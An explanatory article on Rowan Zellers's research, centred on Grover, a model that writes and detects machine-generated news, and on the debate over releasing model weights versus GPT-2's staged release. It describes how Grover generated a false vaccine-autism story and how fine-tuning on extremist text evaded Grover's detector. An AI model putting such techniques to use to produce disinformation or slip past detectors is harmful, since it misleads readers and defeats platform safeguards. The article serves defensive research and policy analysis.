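# Rowan Zellers and the Grover Argument for Releasing Neural Fake-News Generators

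## Who is Rowan Zellers, and what has he worked on?

Rowan Zellers is an AI researcher who builds models that combine language with images, video and sound. He earned his PhD at the University of Washington, then worked at OpenAI, and is now at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In 2019, while still a student, he was lead author of *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced Grover, a program that writes news articles to fit a headline and can also detect machine-written ones. Zellers writes on his website that the best defence against Grover turned out to be Grover itself, which in his view shows why researchers should release strong text generators to the public. The question was in dispute at the time, and a few months earlier OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, its own text generator, for fear of misuse.

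A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token). It can serve as a generator because repeating the prediction produces new text. A detector classifies a finished text as written by a person or a machine. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, and arguments about "releasing" a model are mostly about who gets them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular task.

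### Career

Zellers was at the University of Washington from 2016 to 2022. His thesis supervisors were Yejin Choi, who specializes in language, and Ali Farhadi, who specializes in computer vision. He also spent much of that time at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Most industry teams he knew of worked on either language or vision, and he didn't want to pick one.

Zellers went on the job market in late 2021 meaning to become a professor. He describes about 160 one-on-one interviews, mostly with professors, in *Reflections on the CS academic and industry job markets (part 1)*. He then turned down every academic offer and signed with OpenAI. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, he says that he liked San Francisco, but that his main reason was the time and money his research would require. Building a large system and showing that it improves with scale could take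 years of graduate students' time and more than $100,000 of computing, and he thought both figures were growing exponentially. Universities reward a long list of papers, which such projects don't produce. He expected academics to move towards building on other people's models, and thought that in seven years, about when he would come up for tenure, there might be no academics left working on his kind of problem.

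Zellers says he worked on image understanding and evaluation for GPT-4 (2023) and led video perception for GPT-4o (2024), a model that handles language, vision and sound together in real time. His work on GPT-4o ranged from the architecture and training data to the evaluations. He says he is now at Thinking Machines, doing "realtime multimodal" work across language, vision and voice.

### Adversarial filtering: SWAG and HellaSwag

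The part of his early research that leads most directly to Grover is a method for writing test questions. Researchers often test a model's common sense with multiple-choice questions, and when people write the wrong answers, their wording can hint at which answers are wrong. On SNLI, an older test of whether one sentence follows from another, a simple program that counts words and short phrases scored 67% without access to the first sentence, while guessing the most common label scores about 34%. A high score on such a test may only mean that the model has learned how hired workers phrase false statements.

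Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a machine write the wrong answers and used other machines to throw out the ones that were easy to spot. Each SWAG question gives a caption from a video and the first words of the next caption, and asks which of four endings comes next. A woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. Does she set her fingers nervously on the keys, or smile with someone as the music plays? The right answer is normally the real next caption. The wrong ones come out of a loop, adversarial filtering:

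1. A language model, fine-tuned on video captions, writes 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them become the provisional wrong answers.
2. The program splits all the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. On the training part, a detector learns to tell real endings from machine-written ones. SWAG's detector combined four small models that respond to style, such as the length of a sentence, its choice of words and how predictable the wording is.
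4. On the test part, the detector scores every ending, with higher scores for endings that resemble real ones. A wrong ending counts as easy if it scores below the real one. For each question the program removes easy endings, two at a time, and puts in unused ones that score higher.
5. The program goes back to step 2 with a new random split and a newly trained detector, and stops once the detector's accuracy no longer falls.

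If f is the detector's score, x⁺ the real ending and x⁻ⱼ a machine-written one, then ending j is easy when f(x⁺) > f(x⁻ⱼ), and a spare ending k can replace it when f(x⁻ₖ) > f(x⁻ⱼ). The reshuffling in step 2 eventually puts every question in the test part, so the finished set is hard for that kind of detector however it is divided.

In SWAG, the detector's accuracy fell from around 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then read the remaining endings, because a filter that searches for convincing wrong answers will also find some that are good answers. Each worker saw the real ending alongside five machine-written ones, and the researchers removed any machine-written ending that the worker rated best or called gibberish. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions and cost about $23,000. Five people voting together answered 88% of questions correctly, and the best model at the time answered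 59%.

That gap lasted about two months, until Google published BERT in October 2018. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words, and after fine-tuning on SWAG it scored over 86%. Zellers and colleagues had warned that a filter based only on style would probably miss subtler traces.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) looked for those traces by removing parts of the question. BERT scored 86.7% on whole questions and 74.8% when given only the four endings. When the researchers also shuffled the words inside each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly above the best earlier model's score on whole questions. BERT didn't need the event in the video for most of the test, because fine-tuning had mostly taught it what SWAG's machine-written endings look like.

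The weak point was the generator. When the researchers reran the filter with BERT as the detector on endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy settled at roughly 75%, far above the 25% expected by chance, because the pool held too few convincing endings. On endings from GPT, the 2018 forerunner of GPT-2, its accuracy dropped below 30%. A good test therefore needs a strong generator as well as a strong detector.

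HellaSwag used GPT as the generator and the large version of BERT as the detector. It also used longer text, adding how-to articles from the website WikiHow to the video captions. The filter pushed BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences, and only 50% with three, because a longer passage gives a detector more evidence. Longer passages also help people. Before any human checking, people picked the right ending for only 60% of the short video captions, where endings averaged 13 tokens, but for 93.5% of the WikiHow passages, where two-sentence endings averaged 41. The researchers wanted passages long enough for GPT to write something absurd and short enough for BERT to miss it. They called this range the "Goldilocks zone" and settled on two-sentence endings after about three sentences of context. In one wrong ending, GPT wrote that drivers should stop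 at a red light for no more than two seconds. The researchers also kept the short captions, but only after workers had removed plausible wrong endings over several rounds.

At release in 2019, people scored 95.6% on the 70,000 questions and BERT scored 47.3%. Every other model scored lower than BERT, even though the filter had targeted BERT. Zellers and colleagues also extrapolated from existing models' scores and the computing each had used. They estimated that reaching human-level performance would take one graphics card about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods or hardware improved.

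By 2025, developers routinely reported HellaSwag scores when they launched models, and OpenAI had included one in its technical report for GPT-4. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, answered about 92% of HellaSwag correctly. But they also found good reason to doubt what the scores measure. When they deleted the question and left only the endings, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Memorised answers can't fully explain this, since the models also repeated many of their wrong choices.

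The 68% figure sounds slightly worse than it is. Qwen 2.5 scored about 70% without the question and 92% with it, so seeing the question added about 22 points. But the endings alone had raised its score from 25%, the level expected by chance, to 70%. Chizhov and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review all 10,042 questions in the public test portion, and checked a sample of its judgements against human annotators. It flagged wildly implausible wording among the wrong endings in 85% of questions (one tip recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats") and more than one acceptable answer in 8%. HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, though Chizhov and colleagues grant that it can still help to rank models alongside other tests.

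Much the same thing happened to SWAG, but faster. Later models can easily rule out endings that got past the best detector of 2019. Zellers and colleagues had expected this and proposed building a new test in the same format whenever models solved the old one, using the strongest generator and detector available at the time. Grover, which also came out in 2019, pitted a generator against a detector on news rather than exam questions.

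### Learning from more than text

The HellaSwag paper also contains a conjecture that runs through most of his other work. People, it proposes, answer such questions by thinking about the state of the world, which the words only partly describe. Writers leave out what everyone knows, so a model might need an enormous amount of text to pick up the obvious. Zellers (2022), in *Grounding Language by Seeing, Hearing, and Interacting*, his doctoral thesis, turns this into a general complaint. Models that learn only from text, or from pictures with text attached, are "ungrounded", and have trouble connecting language to anything beyond it. (The thesis has chapters on SWAG, HellaSwag and the projects below, and none on Grover.)

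HellaSwag can't settle whether text is enough. Qwen 2.5, a text model, scored 92% on it, but got much of that score without being given the question. The other projects approach the problem in different ways.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning, or VCR, tests understanding of pictures. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, collected 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes, for example why one diner is pointing at another. A model has to choose the right answer from four options, then the right reason for it from four more. The wrong answers are correct answers to other questions, rather than text written by a generator. A matching procedure picks answers that are relevant to the new question but don't mean the same as its correct answer. Since every answer appears once as right and three times as wrong, the wording alone should not reveal which answer is correct,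 and a version of BERT that saw only the answers scored barely above chance. In 2018, people got both answer and reason right 85% of the time, and the researchers' own model did so 44% of the time.

In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) replaced multiple-choice questions with requests for advice. They argue that it may be impossible to build a set of multiple-choice questions with no giveaways, or to know that one has done so. They add that the right choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so training on such questions rewards a model only for learning whatever little separates right answers from wrong ones. They instead took 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit, had models reply, and asked crowd workers whether each reply was more helpful than the top-rated human one. The best model, Google's T5, won 14% of the time after training on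 600,000 pieces of advice. GPT-3, which was much larger but had no such training, won 4%, while the second-best human reply won 41%. The method has probably remained more useful than these 2020 scores, because it draws new questions for every round.

*PIGLeT* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of the conjecture. The researchers trained a small model in THOR, a simulated house where a robot can slice an apple or throw a vase. The simulator describes each object by 42 attributes, such as its temperature and whether it is broken. The model learned what actions do to objects from 280,000 changes of state, and the researchers then joined it to a language model using only 500 examples with English descriptions. Given a sentence such as "the robot throws the vase", the combined system had to predict every attribute of the objects afterwards. It was right 81% of the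 time, against 64% for a version of T5 about a hundred times its size. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 22%, below the 25% achieved by assuming that nothing ever changes. The result favours learning by interaction, but the simulated world had only 20 possible actions and a fixed list of attributes, which the model received directly instead of having to infer them from images.

Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) returned to messy data in *MERLOT*, training a model on 6 million YouTube videos with automatic transcripts and no human labels. The model learned by matching frames to the words spoken around them, filling in missing words, and putting scrambled frames back in order. The aim was for it to learn what usually happens before and after a given moment, which captioned photographs rarely show. After fine-tuning, MERLOT chose the right answer to 80.6% of VCR's questions,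 compared with 65% for the original VCR model.

A year later, *MERLOT Reserve* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2022) added sound and raised the number of videos to 20 million. The new model learned by picking out which snippet of speech or audio belonged in a gap, so it could use the sound of popcorn popping, for example, to learn about the picture. It beat earlier models on VCR by more than five points, though only part of that improvement came from sound. In a controlled comparison after one pass through the training data, adding audio raised accuracy on VCR's questions from 69.7% to 70.7%. The gain is small, but VCR uses still images, so what the model learned from sound carried over to a task with no sound in it.

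## How does Grover write news articles and detect machine-written ones?

*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, treats fake news as a game between two players. The adversary produces false stories, usually to earn advertising money from clicks or to spread propaganda. The stories have to look real to readers and to the other player, the verifier, who tries to tell real news from fake. The verifier can collect unlimited real news but has few fake stories from any one adversary. Platforms are in roughly this position. When a platform blocks an account, it can use that account's stories as training data, but it has little data on a new account.

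The idea behind Grover comes from computer security, where researchers plan defences around a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants and can do. Grover can be used both to generate fake news, as an attacker would, and to detect it. An adversary would need a generator that was controllable as well as fluent, since propaganda must make a particular point in a suitable style. GPT-2 gave people only loose control, because they steered it by typing an opening for it to continue.

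### Writing an article field by field

A language model normally treats a document as one string of tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The probability of the whole is the probability of each token given the ones before it, multiplied together:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Grover splits an article into five fields: the domain (the website, which also indicates the style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. It models p(domain, date, authors, headline, body), so a user can fill in some fields and have Grover write another.

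If the fields always came in that order, Grover could easily write a body to fit a headline but not a headline to fit a body. Training on every order would fix this, but five fields have 120 possible orders, so the researchers reduced the number. For each training article, the program randomly splits the fields into two groups, puts each group in the standard order, and trains the model to predict one group followed by the other. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. The program also drops individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so the model learns to write with little or no context.

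Special markers show where each field begins and ends. The paper's example is a false article about vaccines:

1. The adversary supplies the domain wired.com, the date May 29, 2019, and the headline "New Research Shows that Vaccines Cause Autism", but no author.
2. The program adds the marker that opens the body. Grover writes until it produces the closing marker, and attributes the invented finding to the University of California, Davis.
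3. With the body added to the context, Grover makes up an author, Justin Furillo.
4. The adversary removes the original headline, and Grover writes a new one from the other four fields: "Vaccines Might Be a Bigger Threat to Your Child's Future Than You Realized".

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Grover-Base (124 million parameters), Grover-Large (355 million) and Grover-Mega (1.5 billion). No large collection of news articles with these fields existed, so the researchers built RealNews from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. RealNews contains 120 gigabytes of text from 5,000 news sites. The training articles came from archives dated December 2016 to March 2019, and the researchers kept articles published in April 2019 for testing.

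Zellers and his colleagues first measured how well Grover predicted the new articles, using perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Grover-Mega reached 8.7 when it had the other fields as context. Supplying those fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points, while the two smaller Grovers beat GPT-2 models of the same size by more than 5 points. Most of Grover's advantage in prediction therefore probably came from training on news. The fields are mainly useful for controlling what Grover writes.

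### Choosing the next word

A trained model gives a probability for every possible next token, but the program still needs a rule for picking one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable text makes GPT-2 repeat itself, while picking each token at random according to its probability makes it incoherent. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns that speak perfect English, and random sampling produced animals that say "Lunch, marge." The paper attributes the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get picked too often.

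Their solution was nucleus sampling, or top-p. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. The set shrinks when one word is almost certain and grows when hundreds are plausible, whereas an older method, top-k, always keeps the same number of tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why discarding unlikely tokens works. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that the program never picks one that would be impossible in real language.

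Grover mostly uses nucleus sampling. In early experiments its articles were better, and harder to detect, than with top-k.

### How people rated the articles

The researchers asked crowd workers to rate 100 articles from each of four categories: news from reputable sites, Grover-Mega's versions of such news, articles from propaganda sites, and Grover-Mega's versions of those. Three workers scored each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness.

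Grover's ordinary news scored lower than human-written news, but its propaganda scored higher than human-written propaganda, with an average trustworthiness of 2.42 compared with 2.19, a statistically significant difference. Grover could have earned the higher score by ignoring the propaganda headlines and writing about something milder, so the researchers also had workers rate how well each article's body matched its headline. Grover's propaganda averaged 2.64 and the human-written propaganda 2.85, so Grover had mostly kept to the subject.

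The study is better evidence about style than about belief, because workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source and were not asked whether its claims were true. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), suggested that Grover might have carried the style of reputable news over to propaganda. An example in the paper's appendix fits this reading. A Natural News article against fluoridated water scored 1.7 for trustworthiness, while Grover's version, in the style of the Huffington Post, scored 2.7, although it warned about "over-medicating the fluoride vaccine". The reviewer also objected that the propaganda sites included none from the far left. The result is still some cause for concern, because a respectable style is useful to an adversary.

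### Turning the generator into a detector

The researchers turn Grover into a detector with a small change. They add a special token to the end of an article and take the list of numbers the model computes at that token, which depends on the whole article. An extra layer turns those numbers into a label, "Human" or "Machine". The researchers then fine-tune the model on labelled articles.

These labels describe who wrote an article, whereas the verifier in the game is supposed to sort real news from fake. This was the main objection in NeurIPS's summary of the reviews (2019), since an accurate machine-written report of a basketball game is very different from a hostile article meant to misinform. Zellers and colleagues accept that their detectors rely mainly on statistical patterns in the wording and don't check evidence. They also note that RealNews includes sites that already published articles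 made from templates.

To test the detectors, the researchers had Grover write new bodies for 10,000 articles from April 2019 and used another 10,000 articles from that month as human-written examples. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and used 8,000 articles for the final test. They tried six values of p between 0.9 and 1 and reported results for the value at which each detector was least accurate.

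The table shows the percentage of articles each detector labelled correctly when given one article at a time. Guessing would give 50%. FastText is a simple program that classifies articles by their words and short phrases.

| Detector | Weights | Articles by Grover-Mega | Articles by Grover-Large | Articles by Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 80.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
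| BERT-Large | 340 million | 73.1 | 75.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 70.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

Every score rose when the detector had to classify a real article and a machine-written one as a pair, with the same headline and other details. In this test, Grover-Mega scored 97.4% on its own articles. A platform would seldom have such a pair to compare.

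The paper's summary contrasts Grover's 92% with 73% for the best existing detector. That comparison sets Grover-Mega against BERT-Large, which has less than a quarter as many weights. Grover-Large is about the same size as BERT-Large, and there the scores are 80.8% and 73.1%. So Grover is still ahead at equal size, but by about 8 points instead of 19. (BERT had some extra training on RealNews before the test, so the news style was not new to it.)

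The 92% figure also benefits from the similarity between the generator and detector, which came from checkpoints (saved copies) of the same training run. The detector started from Grover-Mega's weights after 700,000 training steps, and the generator used the weights after 800,000. Zellers and colleagues say they did this to minimize the overlap between the two. A NeurIPS reviewer couldn't see how it did so, and the doubt seems justified, since the two models shared seven-eighths of the generator's training. A verifier facing an unknown adversary wouldn't have an earlier copy of the adversary's model. Grover-Large's 80.8% doesn't have this advantage, although the model was trained on the same news as Grover-Mega.

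### When examples are scarce

The main test is also easier than the game because it gives the detector many articles (5,000) from the exact adversary. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which the detector had far fewer articles from Grover-Mega and no information about p. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, when the detector had only a small number of Grover-Mega articles.

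They then made up the shortfall with articles from a weaker model, Grover-Large, written at random values of p between 0.9 and 1. With 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega and the rest of the 5,000 from Grover-Large, accuracy rose to about 78%, and it approached 92% as the share from Grover-Mega grew. The 78% is probably the best estimate of how the verifier would do in the game as described. It also shows that a defender can use one generator to prepare for another, although Grover-Large had the same design as Grover-Mega and was trained on the same news.

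There is less evidence about unrelated generators. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Zellers reports that Grover detected news written by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without training on any GPT-2 articles. This was higher than its accuracy on its own articles, perhaps because GPT-2 wasn't trained specifically on news and so wrote less convincing articles. The result would be more informative with GPT-2's score on the same articles, and two reviewers had asked for such comparisons.

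*Grover* (2019), the project's web page, warns that accuracy might fall in practice and that both missed fakes and false alarms have serious consequences. False alarms could be very common even at 92% accuracy. If the detector mislabeled 8% of each kind of article, and 100 of every 10,000 articles on a platform were machine-written, it would catch 92 of those 100 and wrongly flag 792 human-written articles.

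### What gives machine-written text away

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's success at detecting machine-written articles to two side effects of how a generator picks its words, and reducing one makes the other worse.

If the generator samples freely, its text drifts away from human writing. In training, Grover only predicts the next token of something a person wrote, but when it writes an article it continues its own text. Because of this mismatch, called exposure bias, one odd token creates a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes further odd tokens more likely. The researchers measured the drift by calculating Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Perplexity was higher on the model's own freely sampled text than on human text, and the gap widened as the article went on. Setting p to 0.96 lowered the perplexity and slowed its growth.

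Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as the reason one error leads to others in long outputs. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) mentions a 2019 analysis in which Schmidt questioned how large the effect is in open-ended writing. Grover does drift, but exposure bias may not be the only cause.

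Nucleus sampling limits the drift but leaves a gap where the tail should be. People sometimes use words that the model considers very unlikely, and a nucleus-sampled text never does. Suppose each token in a human text has probability p of falling inside the nucleus. Then a text of n tokens stays inside it from beginning to end with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.96:

- 100 tokens: 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%
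- 500 tokens: 0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014, or about one in 700 million

Every token in a nucleus-sampled text comes from inside the nucleus, so a detector that could work out the nucleus at each step could rule out that generator at that setting by finding a single token outside it.

The formula assumes that the generator's probabilities match how often people actually use each word in a given context. Even then, pⁿ is a minimum, because the nucleus holds at least p of the probability and often more, such as 99% when one token has a probability of 0.99. If the probabilities are right only on average, multiplying them also assumes that unusual words appear independently. They probably cluster in certain texts, such as those full of slang or technical terms, which would leave more of the other texts entirely inside the nucleus. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar objection to multiplying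 a model's error rate across all the tokens it writes.

The exact odds are therefore unreliable, but longer texts should still be much easier to detect. Even if the nucleus contained 98% of the probability at every step, only about one in 24,000 human texts of 500 tokens would stay inside it. The same effect had appeared with HellaSwag's filter, and Zellers and colleagues found that adversarial filtering didn't work well on full-length articles.

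A higher p allows more drift while a lower p cuts off more of the tail, so an adversary has to balance the two. Detection was hardest with p between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector.

The missing tail could also explain why Grover beat BERT. The nucleus depends on the generator's own probabilities, so a detector that assigns different probabilities may misjudge where the tail was cut off. Zellers and colleagues point out that BERT-Large did worst at a considerably lower value of p than Grover-Large did. They also suggest that the traces are easier to detect for a model that reads from left to right, as Grover does and BERT doesn't. Reading direction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also reads from left to right, and the version with the same size and architecture as Grover-Large scored 8 to 13 points lower. Much of that difference probably arose because Grover-Large was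 trained on the same news as the generator.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments show that the traces exist and that accuracy changes with p, but one reviewer complained that they don't show how the detector recognises text written with a restricted p. If the explanation is right, a different kind of generator might escape detection. Zellers and colleagues expected that models able to write text in any order might evade a Grover detector. They also expected that training a model on its own output might avoid exposure bias, though in 2019 such training often made models worse at language tasks.

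## Why did Zellers argue for releasing Grover, and does the argument work?

Zellers made his case while OpenAI was trying a more cautious approach with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI then released the rest in order of size and looked for misuse between releases, a method it called staged release. The 355-million version came out in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

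Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, over those nine months, OpenAI's researchers monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI had much less insight into states and skilled criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

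OpenAI also shared the larger versions with four outside research groups. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the chosen stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to real Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the difference between the two largest versions was smaller than the difference between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so releasing the largest version probably added less risk than releasing the 774-million one.

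By November OpenAI had seen little evidence of misuse and many useful applications, such as tools that complete a programmer's code. It had also concluded that secrecy wouldn't work for long, because others could copy the model from its published description. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible.

There was little misuse of GPT-2 during the nine-month delay, but that doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. Staged release may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring gives some support to the second explanation, at least for amateurs, who showed little ability to use even the versions they had.

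### The argument for release

Zellers writes in The Gradient that OpenAI's experiment partly inspired his team's release plan, but he objects to how OpenAI treated researchers. It demonstrated the full GPT-2 to journalists, but at first showed people working on defences only a weaker version. He gives three reasons for sharing Grover more widely.

Zellers's first argument is that Grover couldn't do much damage yet. News articles are long and draw on a lot of knowledge about the world, which makes machine-written ones easier to spot. Propaganda also has to stay on message, and an adversary would still need a lot of human labour to direct Grover.

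Secondly, withholding Grover wouldn't stop a serious adversary, who could build something similar or larger. Zellers puts the cost of Grover-Mega at $35,000. The figures that Zellers and colleagues give in the paper support this. Training took 256 processor cores two weeks, or 336 hours, at $0.30 per core-hour:

256 × 336 × $0.30 ≈ $25,800

Collecting the news articles cost another $10,000. The total covers one successful training run, without salaries or failed experiments, so a newcomer would have paid more, though still a small sum for a government.

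His third reason is that research on defence needs the weights. Researchers who have them can study attacks the original team didn't try, such as other ways of choosing words or other subjects. They can also fine-tune the generator into a detector. Zellers considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but thought any such system would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of research.

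If all three claims hold, keeping a research prototype secret hinders defenders more than attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" also warns that if generators stay private, there will be "little recourse" against attacks.

### How the team released Grover

The team released Grover more cautiously than readers of the argument might expect. In June 2019 it published its code and the weights of the two smaller models. Researchers had to apply for Grover-Mega, and the team checked each applicant. It had approved more than 30 research teams by the time Zellers wrote his article.

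Grover-Mega's weights became public on September 17, 2019. A notice on the *Grover* code page says that anyone could now download them without filling out the form. The team's stated position was that researchers should have access to possibly dangerous models. It thought Grover-Mega was of little use to anyone else, since the model was expensive to run and a free demonstration was already online. Several months had also passed, and other groups had released large language models, so the team saw "little harm" in a full release. (It kept the form for the RealNews training articles.)

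Grover therefore had a staged release too, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. They praise the Grover team's threat modelling, mention talks between the two groups, and thank Zellers for his feedback. The two sides disagreed more about how much weight to give the defensive benefit than about how to release a model.

### Was Grover harmless?

The claim of limited danger is in tension with the paper, which calls the threats "real and dangerous" and reports that crowd workers trusted Grover's propaganda more than human-written propaganda. Both could be true if detectors limit the harm. But however accurate a detector is in the laboratory, it protects readers only on platforms that use it.

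The need for human labour is a better reason to think the danger was limited. OpenAI also found it hard to get consistently convincing text from a language model without close supervision. But picking the best few of 20 stories, as Kreps and McCain did, takes little work, and readers found the chosen stories about as credible as real journalism.

Public weights also make it easier to keep a model's output consistent with a chosen viewpoint. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models quickly learned to produce text that consistently supported the ideology they were trained on. Fine-tuning also made their output much harder for Grover to detect. Zellers was right that the models of 2019 were hard to control without further training, but anyone with the weights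 and some technical skill could fine-tune them to make them easier to control.

### Who gains from a cheap model?

Zellers's point about cost is correct, but it applies to defenders as well. A large social media company could easily spend $35,000 on its own Grover. Free weights are most useful to groups that can't train a model themselves, including university laboratories and small newsrooms, but also spammers and amateur propagandists.

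Solaiman and colleagues divide possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people with moderate programming skills who might build a tool for spam, and well-funded groups, such as state-backed ones. The researchers expected staged release to affect mainly the first two tiers. Zellers's argument is mostly about the third, whose members could train their own model whether or not he released Grover.

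In 2019 the omission probably didn't matter much, because OpenAI saw no one in the lower tiers making progress. Solaiman and colleagues warned that this could change if someone built an easy-to-use public tool on top of a generator, as had happened with face-swapping software. Public weights make such a tool easier to build.

### Would a released Grover stop a larger generator?

The second and third reasons are also in tension. If serious adversaries will train a larger model than Grover, defenders who rely on Grover will face a generator larger than their detector.

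In the paper's tests, accuracy on Grover-Mega's articles fell from 92% to 80.8% when the smaller Grover-Large was the detector, and to 70.1% with the even smaller Grover-Base. Zellers and colleagues nevertheless cite these experiments as evidence that Grover works "even when the generator is much larger".

That seems too generous. On a platform where 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that is right 70.1% of the time about both kinds would catch 70 of the fakes but wrongly flag about 2,960 human-written articles, so a moderator could not act on its results without a lot of further checking. A detector with 92% accuracy would wrongly flag 792.

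The argument is stronger if Grover is treated as a model for researchers to practise on. Zellers thought the main danger would come from larger future models, and he wanted researchers to start work before those models arrived. Articles from a smaller Grover had already helped train a detector for a larger one when few of the larger model's articles were available. An outdated generator can therefore still be useful to defenders, although this is a weaker claim than saying that Grover is the best defence against Grover.

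### Do defenders need public weights?

Researchers need examples of machine-written text to train a detector, but a laboratory can publish those without releasing the model. In May 2019, OpenAI released samples from all four versions of GPT-2 while still withholding the two largest. The best detector OpenAI later built used a model that wasn't designed to write text, which suggests that samples can be enough to train a good detector.

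But researchers can't use a fixed set of samples to study what happens when an attacker changes the settings or fine-tunes the model, and OpenAI found that both affect detection. Zellers therefore had a good reason to want researchers to have the weights.

The paper's summary presents the results as showing the importance of "public release of strong generators", but the experiments support only the narrower position on the code page, that researchers should have access to them. More than 30 teams were already studying Grover-Mega, or could do so, before it became public, so releasing it to everyone needs some further reason.

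Zellers describes some drawbacks of vetting. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group with a larger generator might choose quite different rules. OpenAI also had trouble with vetting and had to negotiate legal agreements with its partners at length. Solaiman and colleagues suggest checking researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as geneticists do with some shared data. They add that each new partner increases the risk of a leak, while having too few partners would put researchers with little computing power at a disadvantage.

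These drawbacks are real, but they are mostly reasons to improve vetting. The strongest argument for full release is that nobody can know in advance who will have a useful idea, and an application form will deter some of those people. However, a laboratory can't take back weights it has published, while it can approve more researchers at any time.

In OpenAI's short direct reply to Zellers, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helps defence, but answered that it also enables misuse and that the defences "are not impenetrable". They expected platforms to rely heavily on evidence outside the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly someone appears to write. If they were right, platforms can use these methods, which don't need Grover, to catch people using a generator. Publishing one would then do less harm than critics feared, but also less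 good than Zellers hoped.

### Who should decide?

Zellers called for shared norms on releasing models, so that each team would no longer decide alone. These norms would let other researchers reproduce a result in full but discourage anyone from publishing an attack without a defence. He wanted both researchers and the people affected to have a say. For example, he suggested that a team could upload the code for a smaller model, which others would study before reviewers voted on whether to release the full weights.

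Zellers admitted that the sketch had problems. A small model may be a poor guide to a large one, and a vote against release achieves little if a different group publishes something similar the next month. OpenAI had run into the second problem with GPT-2. Before the announcement it didn't know how soon other laboratories would have comparable models, and afterwards it could find out little about attempts to copy GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended that laboratories talk to each other before they publish. OpenAI had also begun working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other groups.

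### Open weights in 2026

By 2026 the dispute had moved on to models that can write software and find security flaws. Thinking Machines, where Zellers now works, has published the weights of several of its models, but the company's policy isn't evidence of his current views.

In *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines announced its first such model on July 15, with its 975 billion weights available from the start. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, that day but withheld its weights for testing. The company published them on July 30 with the post *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

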